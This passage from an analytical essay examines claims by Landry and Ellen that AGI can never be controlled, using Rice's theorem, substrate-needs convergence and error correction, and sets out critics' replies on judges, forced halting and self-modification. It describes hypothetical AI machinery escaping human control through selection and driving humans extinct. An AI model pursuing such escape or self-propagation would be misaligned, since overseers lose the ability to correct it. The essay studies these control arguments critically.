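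In the interview, Landry supports the limits with Rice's theorem from computer science. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out, for example, a general program for checking that a message from an alien civilisation is harmless before anyone reads it. Landry infers that no algorithm can certify an AI as aligned. He considers the theorem one of several independent routes to the same conclusion, since failure at any one step of control would be enough to make AI unsafe, and he thinks every step fails.

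Rice's theorem allows checkers for restricted classes of programs. Roman Yen concedes this in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, but argues that nobody could make a self-modifying AGI write only programs that a checker can handle. A commenter under the summary, apparently Landry, argues that control gets weaker as its target gets more abstract. A computer can correct a flipped bit in its memory because there is a simple test for the error, but there is no such test for "does not eventually kill us all", and the commenter considers even this minimal kind of safety far too abstract to control adequately.

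In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a nine-step summary that Ellen helped edit, Petillo (2024) calls the gap between necessary and possible control a difference in kind. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas even though its atoms move chaotically, because the irregularities average out. They cannot predict very far ahead how three bodies will orbit each other, because small errors grow exponentially. Petillo suggests asking which of these the world resembles more. The answer matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, but less for a controller that keeps measuring and correcting, as a pilot does in rough air.

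### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry argues that the effects left unmanaged by imperfect control would not be harmless. He starts from the fact that every physical part eventually breaks down, so machinery that maintains itself must also make its own replacement parts. It would have to run mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. Meanwhile, its parts would keep changing as new hardware arrived, programs learned from new inputs, and old parts formed new connections.

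Some of these variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or get copied more often, so they will become more common. This doesn't require any part to have a goal. Landry gives the example of the first living cells, many of which may have been unable to reproduce and so left no descendants. He also accepted Rutt's illustration, in which only a few of 10,000 early AGIs in 2050 tend to expand, and those few dominate by 2100.

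Landry calls this process substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that the machinery is made of. The name echoes instrumental convergence, the more familiar worry that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and try to preserve itself because this helps it reach the goal. For example, an AI told to make paperclips might plan to take over every factory it can. That danger comes from the AI's own planning towards goals that it represents, whereas in Landry's process selection acts from outside the AI, on effects that it may not track.

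Substrate-needs convergence would therefore threaten even an AI that began with perfectly aligned goals, which is why Petillo asks whether alignment is enough. This convergence does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence or on the number of AIs. Landry isn't very concerned about such a leap, though he thinks instrumental convergence would speed up the process he describes.

Ellen argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) that built-in mechanisms for finding and removing dangerous variants would remove only the ones they could detect. The others would spread, as resistant bacteria do when antibiotics kill the rest. He also expects selection to work against the mechanisms themselves, because a safeguard that limits growth for the sake of humans makes the machinery less successful at reproducing, while a variant that helps the machinery grow need not harm it. Both arguments assume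 that enough variation gets past error correction for selection to act on, and his critics dispute this.

### What hardware needs and what bodies need

This selection might not harm people if machines and people needed the same surroundings. Ellen's main example of the difference is the silicon chip. He writes that manufacturers must heat silicon dioxide above 1400 ºC to melt it, but that figure fits pure silicon, which melts at 1414 ºC. Silicon dioxide melts at a temperature about 300 degrees higher. He also says that finished chips compute best at extremely low temperatures. A human body would burn in a furnace that hot, and the water in its cells would freeze below 0 ºC. Hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures because it is chemically inert, whereas a body depends on constant chemical reactions.

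Chip factories already reach these temperatures without harming the people who live nearby. Ellen grants that temperature and pressure can be measured and controlled locally, and calls the focus on them misleading. He is more worried about "innumerable other conditions" that selection would favour and that no control system could keep in check, but he doesn't say what they are. The silicon example therefore shows that hardware and bodies differ, but not that machinery would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

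Yen argues that machinery might remove oxygen, which people need, because it makes machinery rust. Yen adds that living things recycle atoms by eating and decomposing each other, but nothing in nature eats hardware, so atoms that go into machinery would not come back. Yen concludes that humans could survive only behind a barrier. The machinery would have to maintain it, because people could not build one that kept the machinery out, and it would have to be perfect forever, because a single hole could let replicating machinery through.

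People would then need to offer the machinery something in exchange for maintaining the barrier. Landry divides all economic value into physical, intellectual and reproductive labour, and argues that humans would have none of these to offer. Robots would be stronger, computers would think faster and more consistently, and people could not survive in the places where machines are made. A reader of Yen's summary objected that this argument applies only to an AI that doesn't already care about humans, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Landry appears to have replied that alignment ultimately depends on a shared metabolism, meaning similar ways of getting energy and materials, so machines would drift out of alignment with humans whatever values they started with, and no method of control can fully prevent this. His case against building care for humans into the machinery therefore still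 depends on the limits of control, even if he is right that people would have nothing to trade.

### The weaker claim, the stronger claim and the 500 years

The limits of control on their own support a claim that Ellen calls uncontainability, which is that no method can validly guarantee that the long-term probability of AGI causing human extinction will stay below some reasonable ceiling. With substrate-needs convergence added, he claims that this probability must approach 1 over time.

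Uncontainability is a claim about what people can guarantee, so it could be true even if the actual risk were 1%. Ellen thinks that, by the precautionary principle, it is reason enough never to build AGI. This is a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof, and one can accept it without believing that AGI would kill everyone. Landry goes further. He told The Jim Rutt Show that extinction is certain over the long term, and doubted that the risk over the next millennium could be below 99.99%.

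A probability could approach 1 over a hundred years or a million. In a footnote to *The Control Problem*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the machinery's components would wipe out life across the ecosystem in under 500 years. By comparison, humans began to cause a mass extinction 3.7 billion years after life began. Ellen says machines would be faster because they could repurpose existing software and infrastructure, copy code while moving very little matter, and reproduce parts in days or months. He adds that the Earth today is very far from the conditions machinery needs, though this better explains why the changes would be drastic than why they would be quick.

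Ellen shows no calculation behind the figure of 500 years, and the time required is very sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose one part in a million is a variant that leaves 1% more copies than other parts at each monthly replacement. The variant will make up half of all parts after about 116 years. With an advantage of 0.1%, this takes about 1,150 years. If error correction removes the variant faster than it spreads, the variant will never make up half of all parts.

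### The state of the formal work

According to *The Control Problem*, a proof should define control, AGI and safety, state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and derive a contradiction between controlling AGI and staying safe. Ellen supplies the definitions but leaves out the formal reasoning, partly to keep the essay brief. Petillo argues only that the conclusion is plausible, and says proving the step about necessary and possible control is beyond the scope of the post.

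In the comments on Petillo's post, a reader who considered that step the crux asked for a link to the proof. Ellen agreed that it was the crux but did not provide a link. He asked whether people would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language, and said there was no point in moving on to the formal version until they understood the premises and the overall shape of the argument. He and his collaborators had held three long calls with two people willing to put in the time, including the existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg. Ellen may well be right that readers would struggle with a proof, but that is not a reason to believe one exists.

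By 2025 the work had become a small research programme. *Limits to Control* lists impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to discover. Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy were due to meet other researchers at the University of Louisville that June, partly to formalise the topic, according to the announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*. HΩ hosted the event, and the reading list in its own *Limits to Control Workshop* includes two papers still marked as forthcoming, one on the limits of control by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. It lists Landry's contributions, including *An Exploration of AGI Uncontainability* and *On Error Detection*, under essays. To prove the stronger claim, someone would have to define a measure of control and show that keeping humans alive always takes more of it than self-sufficient machinery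 can have. They would also have to show that selection turns the shortfall into human extinction.

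## Objections to the impossibility argument and the replies

Ellen's critics dispute that selection must overcome efforts to control machinery that repairs and copies itself, though few deny that selection would act on it. Most made this objection in the comments under *The Control Problem* on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and Ellen replied at length.

### An aligned AI in sole charge

On the EA Forum, a commenter who works on alignment asked what would happen if a single aligned AI ran the world. The AI would see from Landry's argument that machinery left to selection ends up killing people. Because it wouldn't want that, it would make sure that its own decisions, not selection, determined conditions on Earth. The commenter thinks this would require the AI to be aligned enough to object to the outcome and intelligent enough to prevent it, and people would have to build it before another AI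 did irreversible damage.

The commenter also sketched a design in which the first AI's only action would be to design a successor. The successor would carry so much error-correcting code that its copies would be corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death".

Ellen replied that this credits error correction with "a magical quality". He explained why by going through a computer layer by layer. When a stored bit flips, the machine can compare it with spare copies. When a cable garbles a message, a checksum (a number computed from the message) no longer matches. Engineers add the signatures of known viruses to guard against malicious programs. In a neural network, an attacker can plant hidden behaviour through the training data, and known countermeasures catch only a tiny fraction of such attacks. Success at one layer doesn't carry over to the next, and errors are harder to define at higher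 layers. Checking also takes time, so faulty code may act before the check finishes, and the AGI would have to check the checker too.

This last problem is less serious than it sounds. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a computer can work reliably even if all its parts sometimes fail, including the parts that correct errors, as long as failures are rare enough and independent. But his result applies to computations whose correct output somebody has already defined. Ellen is right that error correction can preserve a program perfectly without making it safe, because it also preserves any mistake the first AI made in the design.

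Much then depends on how far the successor has to change. Ellen's layers keep accumulating because AGI, as he defines it, keeps learning and rebuilding itself. An AI with no competitors could freeze most of its design and allow changes only where it can check them. Ellen would answer that machinery has to adapt to survive, and that perfect copies of hardware are infeasible. No factory makes perfect copies either, and manufacturers deal with this by rejecting parts that fall outside a tolerance. His point about adaptation is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much adaptation survival would require.

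The commenter also said that an aligned AI could shut down itself and every other AI if it found no other way to prevent the outcome. People could then survive even if Landry is right, since his conclusion applies only to AGI that continues to exist.

A commenter on LessWrong proposed that, instead of controlling the AI, people give it a mathematically specified goal that keeps its meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes. Ellen answered that an AI with a perfectly stable goal could still fail to foresee the side effects of its own hardware, much as the idea of a circle never exactly fits a real wheel. The commenter doubted that a very capable AI would find this difficult. Ellen said people should not rely on a doubt when the risk is extinction.

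### Mitchell Porter and the sacred cows

The longest exchange was with Mitchell Porter, who thought the ecological side of the argument was valuable but the claim of logical proof was a mistake. He asked why machines would need to ruin the Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system, and why people can toilet-train a child but could not convince a machine civilisation to stay off the planet.

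Ellen gave seven reasons, which Porter condensed to three: children evolved to heed adults and AIs did not, some machines in a large enough population would always stay behind, and those that stayed would benefit from using the Earth to make more machines. Porter answered that the point of alignment research is to supply by design what evolution gave to children. He also cited India's treatment of sacred cows as a case of a more intelligent species restraining itself for many generations. He thought a superintelligence could go further by adding safeguards that would all have to fail at once before anything went wrong.

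Ellen objected that cows and people need almost the same environment, that some people in India do slaughter cows, and that restraint among machines would have to be virtually universal. This last requirement is too strong, because a few rogue machines wouldn't wipe out humanity if the other machines stopped them, just as a few people who slaughter cows don't wipe out India's cattle. Ellen would also need to claim that the other machines couldn't or wouldn't stop the rogue ones.

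His answer about safeguards is better. He says redundancy works in aircraft software because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to keep safe, whereas AGI would keep changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed to handle. Simple arithmetic supports this. If ten independent safeguards each fail in one year out of ten, they will all fail in the same year only once in ten billion years on average. But if some new development defeats all ten together once in a thousand years, that risk is much larger, and an eleventh safeguard of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

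Porter concluded that these arguments supported practical unsolvability, not logical impossibility. He reasoned that some minds in some worlds could manage the problem and others could not, so he asked what makes it intractable in our world for every possible mind. Ellen answered that there is a "fundamental inequality" between control and evolution. Both work through feedback, but a controller can act only on what it can sense, model and reach, while selection acts on any physical effect that helps a component last or multiply, measured or not. Ellen added that the controllable share of effects shrinks as the machinery grows more complex.

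Ellen reported in the thread that a reader of the exchange found this "more asserted than proven". He responded with a longer statement of the inequality and said that a critic would first have to show that selection is simple enough for the machinery to model. It is fair to ask this of a company that wants to build AGI. But Ellen claims that safety is impossible, so he has to show that selection is too complex for the machinery to model, and he didn't. He also told Porter that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development, which is true and doesn't depend on the inequality.

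### What a thermostat has to track

A thermostat, which neither man brought up, is a useful test of the inequality. A living room contains roughly 10^27 air molecules, and the thermostat tracks none of them. It only measures the temperature and switches one heater on or off. It keeps the room warm even though nearly everything that happens there is beyond its control.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out in the 1950s why this is possible. If a controller faces *d* disturbances that all need different responses, and it has only *r* responses, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *d*/*r*. This does limit control, but only disturbances that need different responses count toward the limit. Countless arrangements of molecules make a room too cold, and turning on the heater corrects them all.

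Comparing how many effects selection can use with how many a controller can track therefore doesn't settle whether AGI can be controlled. Landry needs to show instead that selection would push at least one condition people depend on out of range faster than any controller could push it back.

Ellen considers temperature a misleadingly easy case, and told Porter that machinery would also need low oxygen, low water and toxic chemicals. The oxygen example adds little to his argument, because oxygen is easy to measure and the atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of it, so a dangerous decline would probably be slow and visible.

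Toxic chemicals support Ellen's argument better. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as refrigerants that seemed safe because they hardly react with anything. Researchers did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is recovering. Solving the problem did not require tracking individual molecules, but for four decades nobody knew there was anything to measure. People also had a strong reason to act because they need the ozone layer. Self-sufficient machinery would not need the layer, and would protect it only if the machinery cared about people or was forced to.

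### Whether the argument assumes an uncaring AI

The reader who objected that *No People as Pets* only restates the alignment problem had two further complaints about Yen's summary of it.

Most of the summary describes competing silicon life forms, which nobody expects to be safe. Yen also defines "self-agency" as a system having no limits on the decisions it makes, but nobody has to build an AI like that.

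Landry's apparent reply, called a "general theory of alignment convergence", is that alignment depends on a shared metabolism. Human history counts against this theory, because people have almost identical metabolisms and have often enslaved and killed one another. In ecology, species with the same needs often compete hardest. The theory is right that agents with the same needs have a common interest in clean air and water. But that shared interest is only one possible reason to protect people's surroundings, and the reader was asking whether designers could supply another.

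### Rice's theorem and particular programs

The reader's point about limits also applies to Landry's use of Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for how programs behave. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied the theorem to AI safety. A reply the following month from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), gives the core of the proof in three lines of code. The proof supposes that a checker could tell whether any given program will ever do something unsafe. For any harmless program, we can write a new one that runs it and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe only if the harmless one eventually stops, so the checker could tell whether any program ever stops, which no procedure can do.

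The proof shows that no single procedure can check every program, but engineers only need to understand the one they are building. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to apply the proof to a single superintelligence by supposing that it could run any program as part of itself. CSER replies that designers could leave that ability out, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require it. CSER grants that complex AI may still have unintended consequences.

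Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can still stay within limits. A chess program that can choose only from a list of legal moves will make a legal move, even if nobody can predict which one.

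Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI along these lines. One method is to start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Another is to add a second program, a judge, that inspects each of the model's outputs and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs then always pass the judge's check, however unreliable the model is, as long as both programs always finish running.

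Melo and colleagues admit that writing the judge is the hard part, since it has to capture what people value. The guarantee can also fail when someone runs the model in a loop, as AI agents do, because the judge approves single outputs and the loop may never end. They propose forcing the system into one of a few final states after a limited number of steps, and suggest about 32 such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. They stress that halting makes alignment possible to check but doesn't produce it, although they gave the journal version a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). An AI that has to stop is also not the self-sufficient machinery that Landry has in mind. Forced halting would be a workaround, and a judge that checks outputs could still miss the physical side effects that worry him.

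Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that halting is not enough for an AI that rewrites itself. In principle, one can check a single finite system exhaustively, though this may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can certify a property for all finite systems, and self-modification might produce any of them. The main theorem treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

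That conclusion does not follow, as an example in the paper shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each successor can answer only the input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows the rule can predict what will happen to a safe program. The only difficulty is finding out whether the current program is safe. A weaker conclusion is correct: some rules for self-modification make the next version's safety undecidable. For example, a rule could make the successor unsafe if some arbitrary program ever stops.

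Gumbau Mezquita says that none of this shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Designers can avoid the theorem's limits by allowing only a small, fixed set of modifications. They could also block every change that comes without a proof of safety. This would reject many harmless changes, but it is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker only has to avoid approving unsafe changes, not judge every case correctly. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some impossibility theorems about AI rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use, and unrestricted self-modification is such an assumption.

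Landry had answered a simpler version of the objection in March 2023, on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 183*). Rutt points out that engineers can't guarantee a bridge will stand either, so they reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Landry replies that engineers have models that predict how a bridge will behave, while nobody has such a model of an AI. He takes Rice's theorem to mean that, in general, nobody can establish even that a system will be 10% aligned for ten minutes. This overstates the theorem, which leaves open how much people can learn about a particular system.

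Rutt then suggests sending a language model a million test inputs and studying the results. Landry agrees that this helps, but says it becomes unreliable once a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as when people publish a chatbot's text and developers train the next model on it. Testers may then not know in advance which features to measure. This is a stronger argument than the appeal to Rice's theorem, and a good reason to distrust any claim that a test covers the next few centuries. But it leaves the size of the risk unknown, whereas Landry says extinction is certain.

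### What certainty would require

A risk that is acceptable for a bridge may be unacceptable for humanity, because small yearly risks add up. The table uses made-up figures to compare three cases, each starting with a 0.1% yearly chance that the machinery causes human extinction.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 500 years | Survival after 5,000 years | Survival in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
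| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the century | 80% | 64% | 0% |

In the last row, the risk is 0.1% in the first century, 0.05% in the second, 0.033% in the third and so on. It keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual extinction, which is as certain in the limit as it is with a constant risk. But the chance of survival takes more than 10^21 years to drop to 1%, far longer than the age of the universe. A proof that extinction is certain over infinite time could therefore mean very little for the decades to centuries that Ellen is concerned with.

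Landry's own figures are much higher. A 99.99% chance of extinction within a millennium requires an average risk of about 0.9% per year. That risk might fall if people and AIs learned from near misses or settled in more places, or rise if Ellen is right that machinery becomes harder to control as it grows more complex. Nobody has measured either trend, since the machinery doesn't exist. To show that extinction is certain, Landry would have to prove that no design could make the yearly risk keep falling fast enough to leave a chance of survival. To defend his estimate of 500 years, he would also have to show that the risk is high from early on.
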